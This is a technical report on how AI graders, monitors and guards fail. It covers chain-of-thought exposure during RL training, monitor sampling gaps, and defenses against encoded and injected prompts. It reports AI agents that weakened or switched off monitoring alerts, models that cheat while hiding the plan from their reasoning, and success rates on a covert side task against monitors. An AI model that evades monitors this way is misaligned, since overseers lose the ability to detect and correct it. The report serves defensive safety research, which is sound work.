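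Many researchers think that graders should score a model's answers and actions without receiving its chain of thought. Monitors read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and this works best if training never rewards the model for making its reasoning look good. Suppose a model attempts a programming task four times and cheats in the same way each time, but states the plan to cheat in its chain of thought only twice. A grader that receives only the code gives all four attempts the same score. A grader that also receives the chain of thought might give 4 to the two attempts that state the plan and 8 to the other two. Subtracting the average of 6 leaves −2 for the first pair and +2 for the second, so the update makes the model less likely to mention cheating without making it less likely to cheat.

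Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to a limited group of customers. It discloses that a technical error allowed reward code to access the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error was confined to tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

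*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes two other incidents. In one, a separate error exposed the chain of thought of Claude Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, graders received the chain of thought of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. A reader's comment on the forum version adds that the problem affected 7.8% of episodes for the later Claude Opus 4.7, and far fewer for Opus 4.8.

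The 8% figure measures exposure, not how often the chain of thought changed a score. Access to the reasoning would have made no difference if the reward code only opened a spreadsheet and checked one cell. One commenter on the forum argued that this was probably true of all the affected tasks, since they reward finishing a job. Another replied that a reward model might well penalise a stated intention to cheat, even if its main purpose was to check the result. The second view has some support from Anthropic, which says that the code that received the chain of thought included preference models (reward models trained on comparisons) in some cases, and that the error would have applied some training pressure to the reasoning.

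Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems as well as before. This is evidence against a hidden code in the wording, but not against the more likely harm, that the model leaves things out of its reasoning. Another test asks a model to complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor. On attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error might have contributed to this increase, but Mythos Preview is also much more capable than the earlier models. Separating the two causes would require training a second version of the model without the error.

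In a later comparison, according to the forum comment, Opus 4.8 did not differ significantly from Opus 4.7 on the secret-task test or on another set of monitoring tests, although it had much less exposure. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison has the same weakness, since the two models probably differ in many other ways.

### OpenAI's evidence and the case for small effects

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake with several models in its GPT-5 series. Some of its graders, which were language models that read a record of each attempt and scored it, had received the chain of thought. OpenAI found the problem by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect this automatically. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT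 during RL"* examines the company's evidence.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had a substantial effect, based on three kinds of evidence. First, it compared scores from graders with and without access to the chain of thought. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions were worded slightly differently. Second, it tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a reader of the chain of thought can work out what the model is doing. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Third, it ran experiments that deliberately graded the chain of thought. The measured properties of the reasoning did not change, even though all but one of the experiments had more affected samples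 than any of the released models.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. It roughly estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large effect, but all three tests could miss a small one.

The comparison of graders can miss small effects. Suppose two graders without access to the chain of thought disagree on 3% of attempts because their instructions are worded differently. If access changed the verdict on another 1%, that effect would be hard to distinguish from the effect of wording. Redwood Research suggests that a more informative measure would be the average difference between scores with and without access, taken over many wordings and divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Averaging would cancel much of the variation due to wording and leave any consistent effect of access.

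Even a tiny effect can matter in training if it is consistent. Redwood Research estimates that if the chain of thought accounts for one ten-thousandth of the standard deviation in scores, training on *N* attempts changes the reasoning about as much as training on *N*/10,000 attempts scored on the chain of thought alone. Training on 100 million attempts would then have about the same effect as training on 10,000 scored that way. The estimate assumes a simple training algorithm that takes small steps, and Redwood Research acknowledges that the teams who run such training probably know much more about how the effect scales.

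The monitorability score could also fail to reflect a change in something rare. In one scenario from the review, the model's chain of thought mentions a wish to gain power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader gives a lower score only in those. The model learns to stop mentioning the wish, but the rest of its reasoning stays the same, so the monitorability score does not change. These cases would make up 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. Redwood Research gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

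The correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Redwood Research argues that training runs at leading companies are so large that even a tiny share of one might exceed the training in most published experiments on this question. The size of these runs is a commercial secret, so outsiders can't check. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they thought the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They may have read enough of the reasoning to know that it contained no such statements.

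Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the mistake suppressed signs of misaligned goals, though this figure is a personal judgement. If it did, a monitor would probably still detect the model reasoning about a harmful action it was about to take. Developers would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals, which they might have used to decide whether to release the model or train later models on its output.

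According to the review, training can also damage the chain of thought without any mistake of this kind. Developers often train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on any habit of leaving things out. Rewarding a model for how its answers look can also affect how it reasons, because the same network writes the answers and the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several threats, including accidental exposure, deliberate training against monitors, and models that reason without writing text, and adds badly specified rewards to them. Keeping the chain of thought away from graders therefore removes only one of the ways it can become unreliable.

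Outside researchers can now make some measurements themselves, because OpenAI has released datasets and code from its work on monitorability. It has also added results to the published safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking and three earlier models. Some of the tests use private or restricted data, so outsiders can't reproduce all of them.

### Two ways to find an exposed field

Redwood Research proposes two checks that might have caught Anthropic's error early. The first is to have someone read a random sample of the exact inputs that graders receive. The sample needs to show the inputs in their final form because the code that defines a training task may appear to leave out the chain of thought, while a template or shared library adds it later.

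If a share *p* of the inputs is defective, the probability that a random sample of *n* inputs contains no defective ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of including at least one, *n* must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. The table applies these formulas to the shares the two companies reported.

| Share of episodes affected | Probability that 100 samples miss the defect | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
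|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 22% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 99% | about 30,000 |

A reader who knew what to look for would almost certainly have caught the 8% defect in an afternoon. If the reader overlooked half of the exposed chains of thought, the effective share would be 4%, and the probability of missing the defect in 100 samples would rise to 1.7%. The sample would have been useless if nobody had told the reader that graders shouldn't receive the chain of thought. Redwood Research thinks poor communication may have been part of the problem.

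For rare defects, a better sampling plan helps more than a larger sample. Chain-of-thought exposure usually comes from a bug in the code for a particular training task, so it tends to affect all of that task's episodes or none. Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 tasks, and one of them, which accounts for 0.01% of episodes, exposes the chain of thought. The laboratory would need to read about 30,000 inputs from randomly sampled episodes to find it reliably, but only 3,000 if it read one from each task. Redwood Research also suggests concentrating on influential parts of training, such as the end, where the earlier Opus 4.6 error occurred.

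The second check needs no human reader. Engineers take a finished episode, change only the chain of thought, and run the grader again. If the grader always gives the same score to the same input, a changed score means the chain of thought reached the grader, because the input would otherwise be the same as before.

Many graders are language models whose scores vary from run to run, so a single difference in score doesn't prove that the grader received the chain of thought. Suppose scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, and changing the chain of thought shifts the average by 0.1. Detecting that shift four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,600 pairs of scores. Comparing the grader's inputs before and after the change avoids this noise, since any difference between them proves that the chain of thought is getting through. A commenter on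 the forum version of the Redwood post similarly suggests that the automatic tests software teams routinely run before deploying a change could include a check that no grader receives the chain of thought.

To judge how much harm an error has done, a laboratory needs to compare both the grader's inputs, to see what it was exposed to, and its scores, to see how much that exposure influenced them. The score comparison also depends on the replacement text. If engineers swap one ordinary chain of thought for another, the scores may barely change even though the grader would heavily penalise an admission of cheating. Adding such an admission to some of the altered versions would test for the rare effect in Redwood Research's scenario.

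The same method can show whether a grader uses the fields it should. Tiwari and colleagues used it this way when they removed the question from mathematics problems.

Redwood Research guesses that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that one person could have built, in about two weeks, a process to catch most such errors before training. These figures are only rough, since Redwood describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as speculation. OpenAI's scan of its past training runs is firmer evidence that automatic detection is practical, although OpenAI found the problem only after releasing the models.

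### When a monitor receives nothing

Missing input can be even harder to notice than the excess input an exposed field gives a gate. During the Cloudflare outage, the company's email filter lost access to a source of data on the reputation of IP addresses. It kept processing messages but detected spam less accurately, and some checks for newly registered domains did not trigger. Cloudflare found no critical effect on customers. But anyone who counted only the emails blocked for coming from new domains would have seen the number fall and might have concluded that less spam was arriving.

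Some gaps in a monitor's input are deliberate, because reading everything costs too much. Anthropic describes two language-model monitors that check its staff's use of its models after the fact. The first reads the model's output, including its reasoning. For most staff, it covers all output from the most common agent software and 5% of other output that shows signs of tool use. The second also reads the prompts. It covers 25% of exchanges in which an agent from the common software takes an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, a further 0.02% of all traffic, and everything the first monitor flags. This system excludes reinforcement learning and most evaluations, and Anthropic uses separate monitors for training.

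These sampling rates cover long tasks better than short ones. If an agent takes ten actions and the second monitor has a 25% chance of sampling each one, the probability that it reads at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Later prompts usually contain the earlier actions, so one sampled exchange can reveal much of what came before. A single action in the 0.2% category has only a one in 500 chance of being sampled. Even if the second monitor detects 90% of the misbehaviour it reads, it would catch only about 0.18% of such cases that the first monitor had not flagged.

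Anthropic argues that these gaps act like a fixed reduction in recall, because the model is unlikely to know about them and exploit them. This argument is reasonable for a model that can't predict which traffic the monitors will read, but it would no longer hold if details of the gaps leaked into the model's training data or prompts. Anthropic removed some of these details from the public version of its report for this reason.

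In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that monitoring alerts had been weakened or switched off during two internal coding tasks (Ghaffary, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, 2026). A lack of alerts therefore does not establish that no misbehavior occurred.

To interpret a lack of alerts, an operator needs to know how many cases the monitor received and how many verdicts it returned. If an agent took 5,000 actions and the monitor has records of only 3,200, the other 1,800 went unexamined. An operator can also send the monitor a known harmful example at regular intervals and raise an alarm if no alert follows. This tests the whole path from input to alert, but it doesn't show whether the monitor would catch other kinds of misbehaviour.

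Guard products have no common default for a missing verdict. Microsoft expects the application to check for an error, Anthropic's coding agent falls back on manual approval, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro leaves the choice to whoever deploys it. A timeout requires the same decision as an error, because the application can't use a verdict that arrives after it has stopped waiting.

Documented length limits are also easy to misread. The stated maximum for HiveTraceGuard-Pro is a length at which its developers confirmed that the model runs, not one at which they measured its recall. A developer using such a model therefore needs to know how recall changes well below the maximum, whether the software rejects or cuts longer texts, and which part it cuts.

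### Which failures become public

These accounts explain how particular faults happened, but they can't show how common such faults are. Cloudflare could hardly have kept its outage secret, because visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages. But nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could have noticed that a grader was receiving an extra field, so a fault of that kind becomes public only if the company looks for it, finds it and decides to publish.

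More disclosures may reflect better checking. When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's repeated errors, it also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought free of such training. OpenAI made its own disclosure soon afterwards. The earlier lack of reports was weak evidence that OpenAI had avoided such training, because it had not yet scanned its past training runs.

A company that publishes an account also decides what to include. When Redwood Research read a draft of OpenAI's post, it lacked the information to assess some of the main claims. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions, but Redwood Research still considers the post unconvincing to anyone who suspects that OpenAI selected its evidence. An outside reviewer with access to the training records could settle some of these doubts. To estimate how often such errors occur, outsiders would also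 need every company that searches for them to report how many training tasks it examined, even when it found no errors.

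## Trials of checks placed in front of the gate

Cloudflare's software detected that its file had too many features, but nothing handled the rejection safely, and this caused the outage. Anyone who puts a check in front of a gate has to decide which inputs it should stop and what happens to the ones it stops.

### Structure and length

The first check examines the record the application is about to send, before a template turns it into a string. Developers write a schema that lists the permitted fields, their types and their allowed values. A validator compares each record with the schema and returns an error identifying any faulty field. If the application must also state whether it wants a prompt or a reply judged, the validator can catch mislabelled turns.

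The schema also needs a rule for content that the gate cannot process. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports tests where a text-only guard screened requests to models that accept images. When the harmful request was inside an image, the guard received only a placeholder and blocked nothing. Every refusal came from the models themselves, but an operator counting refusals could have attributed them all to the guard. A schema that rejects any message with an image would have revealed the gap immediately.

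To check length, the application should apply the template and then count tokens with the gate's own tokeniser, because the template adds tokens. The limit should be the longest input on which the developers have measured recall, which may be far shorter than the longest the model can process. If a text is too long, the check returns an error instead of truncating it. The application can then use chunked detection, pass the text to a classifier tested at that length, or ask the user to shorten it.

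These checks take very little computing time, but they can reject many harmless messages. If 2% of a million daily messages exceed the limit, a service that refuses them all turns away 20,000 messages, nearly all harmless. Users can't fix schema errors, and a faulty update may cause one in every message, so strict validation would stop the whole service. Developers therefore need to test each new version of the application against the schema before releasing it. They also have to choose how to treat unknown fields. If the check rejects them, a harmless new timestamp can cause an outage. Removing them and logging the removal keeps the service running and still keeps stray text, such as a chain of thought, from reaching the gate.

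There is little public evidence on how often such checks stop inputs from reaching AI gates. The case for them rests mainly on the faults described above and on long experience with ordinary software.

### Canonicalisation

A valid record can still contain text in an unusual form. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, allows "é" to be written as one character or as "e" followed by a separate accent. The two forms look the same on screen, but a tokeniser may split them differently. Unicode normalisation converts both to one form. The mildest version merges only such exact equivalents and rarely does harm.

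A stronger form of Unicode normalization, NFKC, also replaces stylistic variants, such as the extra-wide Latin letters used in some East Asian text. This can change the meaning of legitimate text by turning 10⁵ into 105, and 2½ into 21⁄2, which reads as twenty-one halves. NFKC doesn't merge look-alikes from different alphabets, so a Cyrillic "а" stays distinct from a Latin "a". Developers can add a table that maps Cyrillic letters to their Latin look-alikes, but it would turn the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, into the English word "cop".

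Decoding goes further and converts encoded passages into plain text. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Reflex-Guard* with Base64, a common way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their software searches each prompt for Base64, decodes what it finds and marks the result as decoded. A small language model then turns the prompt into a list of 384 numbers, from which a classifier computes a probability of harm. The system blocks the prompt if that probability is at least 0.25.

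Decoding the encoded harmful prompts increased the share the system caught from 7% to 100% and raised the average probability from 0.09 to 0.63. It took less than 0.1 milliseconds. Because the sample had 100 prompts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The same system caught none of 60 prompts from another family, in which a harmful request is disguised as something respectable, such as a research question. Canonicalisation can't help with these prompts because it only corrects the form of a text, and they are already ordinary text with nothing to decode.

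Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 samples with no false positives. Both results are doubtful. The researchers chose the threshold by trying several values on the same 60 samples, and they report no separate test. They also state that most of these samples scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which is too low for a threshold of 0.03 to catch. They state that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, but the classifier's precision at the default threshold of 0.25 was 95.2%, so about one flagged prompt in 20 was harmless and must have scored at least 0.25.

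One suggestion is to apply the lower threshold only to prompts that contain phrases typical of research or teaching. Researchers and teachers would then face a threshold about eight times as strict as everyone else's.

The trial doesn't measure what decoding does to legitimate text, because all the encoded samples were harmful. The detection rule as printed matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, so it matches every four-letter word. "Lamp", for example, decodes to three bytes of gibberish. A safer rule would require a long run of such characters and a readable result, and would keep the original next to the decoded version.

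Other work supports decoding but leaves its effect partly unexplained. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that a guard built to decipher disguised prompts stopped 94.05% of them. That measure counts only harmful prompts, so a guard that blocked everything would score 100%. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) points out that even if decoding fixes a guard, this doesn't show why the guard failed before. The guard may have been unable to interpret the encoded text, or it may have represented the content correctly in its internal activations without this changing its verdict. In the second case, retraining the guard could be a better remedy than adding a decoder for every new encoding.

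Counting a guard's blocks can also exaggerate the benefit of giving it better text. In one set of 100 encoded prompts in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the guard blocked 28 prompts as they arrived, and the protected model refused 34 of the rest. When the guard received the text in the form that worked best for it, it blocked 98, and the model refused one of the other two. The guard blocked 70 more prompts, but the total stopped by the guard or the model rose by only 37, from 62 to 99, because the model would have refused many of them anyway.

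### Keeping the judged text apart from the instructions

Once the text is in a standard form, a template combines it with the gate's instructions. If both are ordinary text in one string, the judged text can look like part of the instructions. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to language models.

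The system has two parts. The first is a program that uses reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries kept for this purpose alone, to mark where the instruction and the data begin. It also deletes any text in the data that would produce those tokens, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because a deletion can leave new matching text, as when removing "ab" from "aabb" leaves another "ab". The second part is a model trained to follow only the text marked as the instruction. Half of the training examples were ordinary. Most of the others had an extra instruction in the data, and the correct answer ignored it.

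The program guarantees, as a grammar can, that the data contains no reserved tokens. The model has only learned to obey the markers, so its obedience isn't guaranteed. The results reflect this difference. When the data imitated the application's own markers, undefended versions of Llama and Mistral followed the planted instruction in 96% of 208 cases, and the defended versions never did. Slightly misspelled markers, which the filter doesn't delete, succeeded at most 1% of the time. Automated searches for effective wording did much better against the defence. One succeeded in 9% of cases on Llama and 36% on Mistral, and another in 58% and 56%.

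The defence hardly affected the quality of ordinary answers. GPT-4 rated Llama's answers better than a reference model's in 67.2% of comparisons without the defence and 67.6% with it. For Mistral, the share fell from 80.0% to 78.7%. The standard error was 0.7 points, so only Mistral's drop is close to significant.

The filter can damage legitimate text, which this comparison may not show. Besides reserved markers, it deletes pairs of hash signs, because imitation markers built from them had some success. Many documents mark a main heading with one hash sign and a minor heading with three, so deleting a pair turns a minor heading into a main one. Developers can avoid some of this damage by setting the tokeniser never to produce reserved tokens from user text, so that the filter doesn't need to delete the reserved markers.

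Chen, Piet and colleagues tested models that follow instructions, and gates may respond differently. A gate's task is simpler in one respect, because its instructions rarely change and everything else in its input is data. But guards built on language models are also vulnerable to planted instructions, and a wrong verdict is usually a single word, which may be easier to induce than a complicated action. A developer would need to repeat the test on the guard itself and count how many verdicts change.

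### Judging a reply together with its request

A well-separated input may still lack information the gate needs. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for prompts and a smaller one for replies, and the second never received the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which first evaluates the prompt alone. As the main model writes its reply, the classifier evaluates each new batch of tokens together with all the preceding text, and the service can stop the reply partway through. The classifier stores its processing of the earlier text so that it doesn't have to repeat that work for each batch. This required no special training because the existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

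The table gives the cost and refusal rate of four designs. The last two send only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier.

| Design | Compute relative to separate classifiers | Share of live traffic refused | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 360 |
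| Two-stage, with an activation probe as first stage | 3.5% | 0.050% | 500 |

The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute because a larger model now processed the replies. The refusal rate roughly halved, so judging the whole exchange apparently did not raise it. These rates include correct refusals, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic refused by mistake.

Most of the headline improvement, from 0.38% to 0.05%, probably came from changes in training, thresholds or traffic rather than the new design. In the table, the version of the original design that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused only 0.073%. The 0.38% figure, from *Constitutional Classifiers*, is also imprecise, because it represents an increase of 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

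According to that paper, the original system used 23.7% as much compute as the model it protected. If the same figure applied to the version in the table, the design that uses the least compute would add less than 1%. Completeness therefore need not take much compute, provided most exchanges never reach the stronger classifier.

### Detecting unfamiliar content and abstaining

An input can pass every check so far and still be unlike anything in the gate's training data. An out-of-distribution detector can flag such inputs so that the gate abstains. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes two ways to abstain, which an application can combine. In deferral, the application sets a confidence threshold and ignores any verdict below it. In explicit abstention, the model is trained to give "I don't know" as one of its answers.

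Researchers often report coverage, the share of inputs that get a verdict, and selective risk, the error rate among those inputs. If a gate gives 9,000 verdicts on 10,000 inputs and 90 are wrong, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 1%. These measures suit gates poorly when harm is rare. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, a gate that allows everything has 100% coverage and a selective risk of 0.1%. Separate figures for harmful and harmless inputs are much more informative.

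Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, trained a detector on about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. Three language models turn each prompt into a list of numbers. The detector checks how closely the prompt's nearest neighbours match those of typical harmless prompts, and flags the prompt if the match is poor. Running the detector every 20 tokens while a model wrote its replies added 1.5% to 6% to processing time.

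They compute FPR95 by setting the threshold to catch 95% of the harmful inputs and measuring the share of harmless ones that the detector wrongly flags. This reverses the usual roles of the two groups. The table gives results for one version of the detector. Social media posts differ from the training prompts in style and purpose as well as content, so they are a far shift. Harmful instructions are a nearer shift because they have the same form as harmless ones.

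| Test set | Content | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive posts | 2.0% |
| Davidson | Hateful and offensive posts | 3.5% |
| HASOC | Hateful and offensive posts | 18.6% |
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful instructions | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | Harmful instructions | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | Harmful instructions | 87.6% |

The detector does well on far shifts but poorly on near ones, except for AdvBench. Even the good results may overstate its ability to detect harm, because the harmless examples in every test came from the same collection of assistant prompts. The detector could have separated social media posts from those prompts by style alone, and it might flag a friendly post about football as readily as an abusive one. Ganguly and colleagues also report stable results in more than 14 languages after training only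 on English, but if the harmless examples were in English, the detector could have separated the other languages from them by language alone.

They report much higher false-positive rates for several existing guards, up to 100%. For guards that return only a label, the 100% figure is an artefact of the measure. If such a guard catches 80% of harmful prompts, it can reach 95% only by flagging everything. When they used a Llama Guard model's underlying scores instead of its labels, it wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts on the HarmBench test, well below their own detector's 58.5%.

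In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to harmless but unfamiliar messages. They trained guards on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery and lies about the results of software commands, then tested whether the guards could detect those failures. They set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations.

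One guard caught 90.8% of familiar harmful conversations, but an average of 38.8% across the seven new kinds. They then added a Mahalanobis detector by computing

combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score,

with λ as large as possible without lowering recall on familiar harmful conversations. Average recall on the new kinds rose to 44.8%. The benefit varied widely. Recall on prompts designed to bypass safety training rose from 46.3% to 64.7%, but recall on insecure computer code rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

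When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard and detector together flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6%, with no loss of recall on the new failures. If 2% of a million daily messages were in Swahili, the wrong flags among them would fall from about 19,700 to about 1,500. The repair is quick, but developers first have to notice the problem, and Swahili speakers would still face more than seven times the intended false-positive rate. A detector based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, raised recall to 43.1% and flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations without added Swahili examples.

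*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a stronger result for a Mahalanobis detector, which separated unfamiliar prompts from familiar ones with an F1 score of 96.1%. Just over half of the 2,004 test prompts were unfamiliar, and those were attempts to bypass safety rules. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a service where most unfamiliar messages are unusual questions from ordinary people.

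Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied deferral to reward models in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. A fast reward model handled the comparisons on which it was confident, and a slower language model that reasons before judging handled the rest. This worked significantly better than sending the slower model the same number of comparisons chosen at random. Random selection is the right baseline because a better judge improves the results whichever comparisons it receives. Like other cascades, the method can't correct mistakes that the first model makes with high confidence.

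### The cost of false rejections

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A check that rejects 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones would reject 950 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones. Only about one in 54 of the rejected requests would be harmful.

| Harmless requests wrongly rejected | Number per day | Share of stopped requests that are harmful, if the check catches 95% |
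|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 66% |

False rejections add up when a request must pass several checks. Five independent checks that each reject 1% of harmless requests together reject 4.9%. Each check may look acceptable to the team that built it, so someone has to measure the combined rate.

At one minute per case, people would need about 850 hours a day, or 106 eight-hour shifts, to review all 50,900 cases. If a stronger model checked them first, catching 90% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones, it would pass on 855 harmful and about 500 harmless cases, which three reviewers could handle. Overall recall would fall from 95% to 85.5%, because the stronger model would miss some harmful cases too. The assumed rates are optimistic, since the cases that the first check stops are likely to be harder than average.

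### Failing open, failing closed and escalating

Developers need a rule for handling rejected inputs and cases when the gate returns no verdict. There are few published comparisons of these rules in live services, so developers choose mostly by estimating the drawbacks of each.

Failing open is most attractive when gate failures are unrelated to content. If a brief fault affects 10,000 requests at random, about ten are harmful. Blocking all 10,000 would turn away about 9,990 legitimate requests, some perhaps urgent. The gate is also rarely the only protection. In the test with 100 encoded prompts, the protected model refused 34 of the 72 prompts that the guard had passed. For a service that suggests recipes, a few minutes without a gate may do no noticeable harm.

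The argument doesn't hold if senders can cause the failure. Some guards often return unparseable verdicts on very long texts, so if the system fails open, anyone who sends a long enough text has a fair chance of getting it through unchecked. Harmful requests would then make up far more than 0.1% of the failures.

The case for failing closed depends on this share and on how bad the harm could be. Let *q* be the probability that a request without a verdict is harmful, *L* the cost of letting a harmful request through, and *c* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better when

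*qL* > (1 − *q*)*c*.

With *q* = 0.1%, blocking is worthwhile only if allowing a harmful request does at least 999 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a harmless one. Helping with a biological weapon, or running an agent's command to delete a company's records, easily exceeds that ratio. If attackers cause half of the failures, *q* is at least 50%, and blocking is better even when the two harms are equal. Failing closed also makes faults easier to notice, as in the Cloudflare outage.

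Escalation can avoid both kinds of error if the second judge is good enough. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even points for sending a case to a human expert, taking into account the cost of the review and the expert's own error rate. In a simple version, a review costs *r* and the expert is wrong with probability ε, so the expected cost of escalating is

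*r* + ε(*qL* + (1 − *q*)*c*).

Suppose that wrongly blocking a harmless request counts as a loss of 1, letting a harmful one through as 1,000, and a review as 0.2, and that the expert errs 5% of the time. Escalation then has the lowest expected loss when *q*, the probability that the request is harmful, is between about 0.03% and 1.5%. Below that range, the review adds more loss than it prevents. Above it, blocking is better because the expert would occasionally let a harmful request through. A service therefore gains little by escalating everything and needs an estimate of *q* for each case. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes one way to get an estimate, using a second model that predicts when an automatic moderation verdict is likely to be wrong and sends those cases to people.

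The best evidence for escalation at scale comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who ran their final system on a month of live traffic without letting it act on the results. The first stage, an activation probe, escalated about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 requests per million. The system would have refused 500, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the escalated cases. The final score for an escalated exchange is

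0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

If the probe gives 2 and the stronger classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7, so the classifier can override a false alarm while the probe's score still affects the result.

Escalating a case to a model is quick, but a person may take minutes or hours, which is too long for most conversations. Attackers can also flood the reviewers with suspicious but harmless cases. When only one case in 54 is harmful, reviewers may start approving cases out of habit. The second judge can also fail to answer, so the service still needs a rule for whether to allow or block the case when that happens.

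One service can apply different rules to different actions. When its monitor is unavailable, a coding agent might continue reading files, wait for a person before sending data outside the company, and refuse to delete a backup. Escalation is easier for graders because no user is waiting. Excluding every answer that lacks a valid score from training can lose useful information. For example, if a grader usually fails on long answers, the language model gets almost no training signal from them. Sending those answers to a slower judge keeps them in the training data.

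## Trials of making the gate itself more robust

A check in front of a gate can stop an unfamiliar input, but it does not fix the gate's own errors. This matters most for reward models, because a language model in training keeps producing new kinds of answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept producing apologies until training collapsed. A filter could have removed the apologies, but only after someone had noticed the pattern.

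Developers therefore also change how they train a gate or compute its scores. Some methods target a known weakness, for example by training on paraphrases, retraining a grader on truncated solutions or sharpening a guard's attention heads. Others are meant to work even when nobody has identified the weaknesses in advance.

### Training on answers that the reward model overrates

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search for answers that a reward model overrates. They start with two reward models, the target *r*₁ and a second model *r*₂, both scaled so that scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In the controlled experiments, the two models differ only in the order of their training data. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train a separate language model, the adversary, whose reward for an answer is

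*r*₁ − λ*r*₂

if *r*₁ exceeds a threshold, and a much lower value otherwise. The threshold for each prompt is the target's average score for ordinary answers to it.

The weight λ is around 10, so the adversary looks mainly for answers that the second model scores very low. Suppose one answer scores 5 and 1 on the two models, and another scores 0.5 and −2. The unweighted difference is larger for the first answer (4 compared with 2.5), even though both models score it above average. With λ = 10, the weighted difference is −5 for the first answer and 20.5 for the second. Removing the unequal weights cut the share of successful attacks from 93% to 16%. An attack counted as successful if the target scored the answer above average while a trusted "gold" reward model scored it near the bottom of the ordinary range.

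Bukharin and colleagues then keep only the answers that score above the threshold and have a weighted difference more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. They pair each one with an ordinary answer that the target rates above average, and the software labels the ordinary answer as better without a human check. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and repeat the search against it. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

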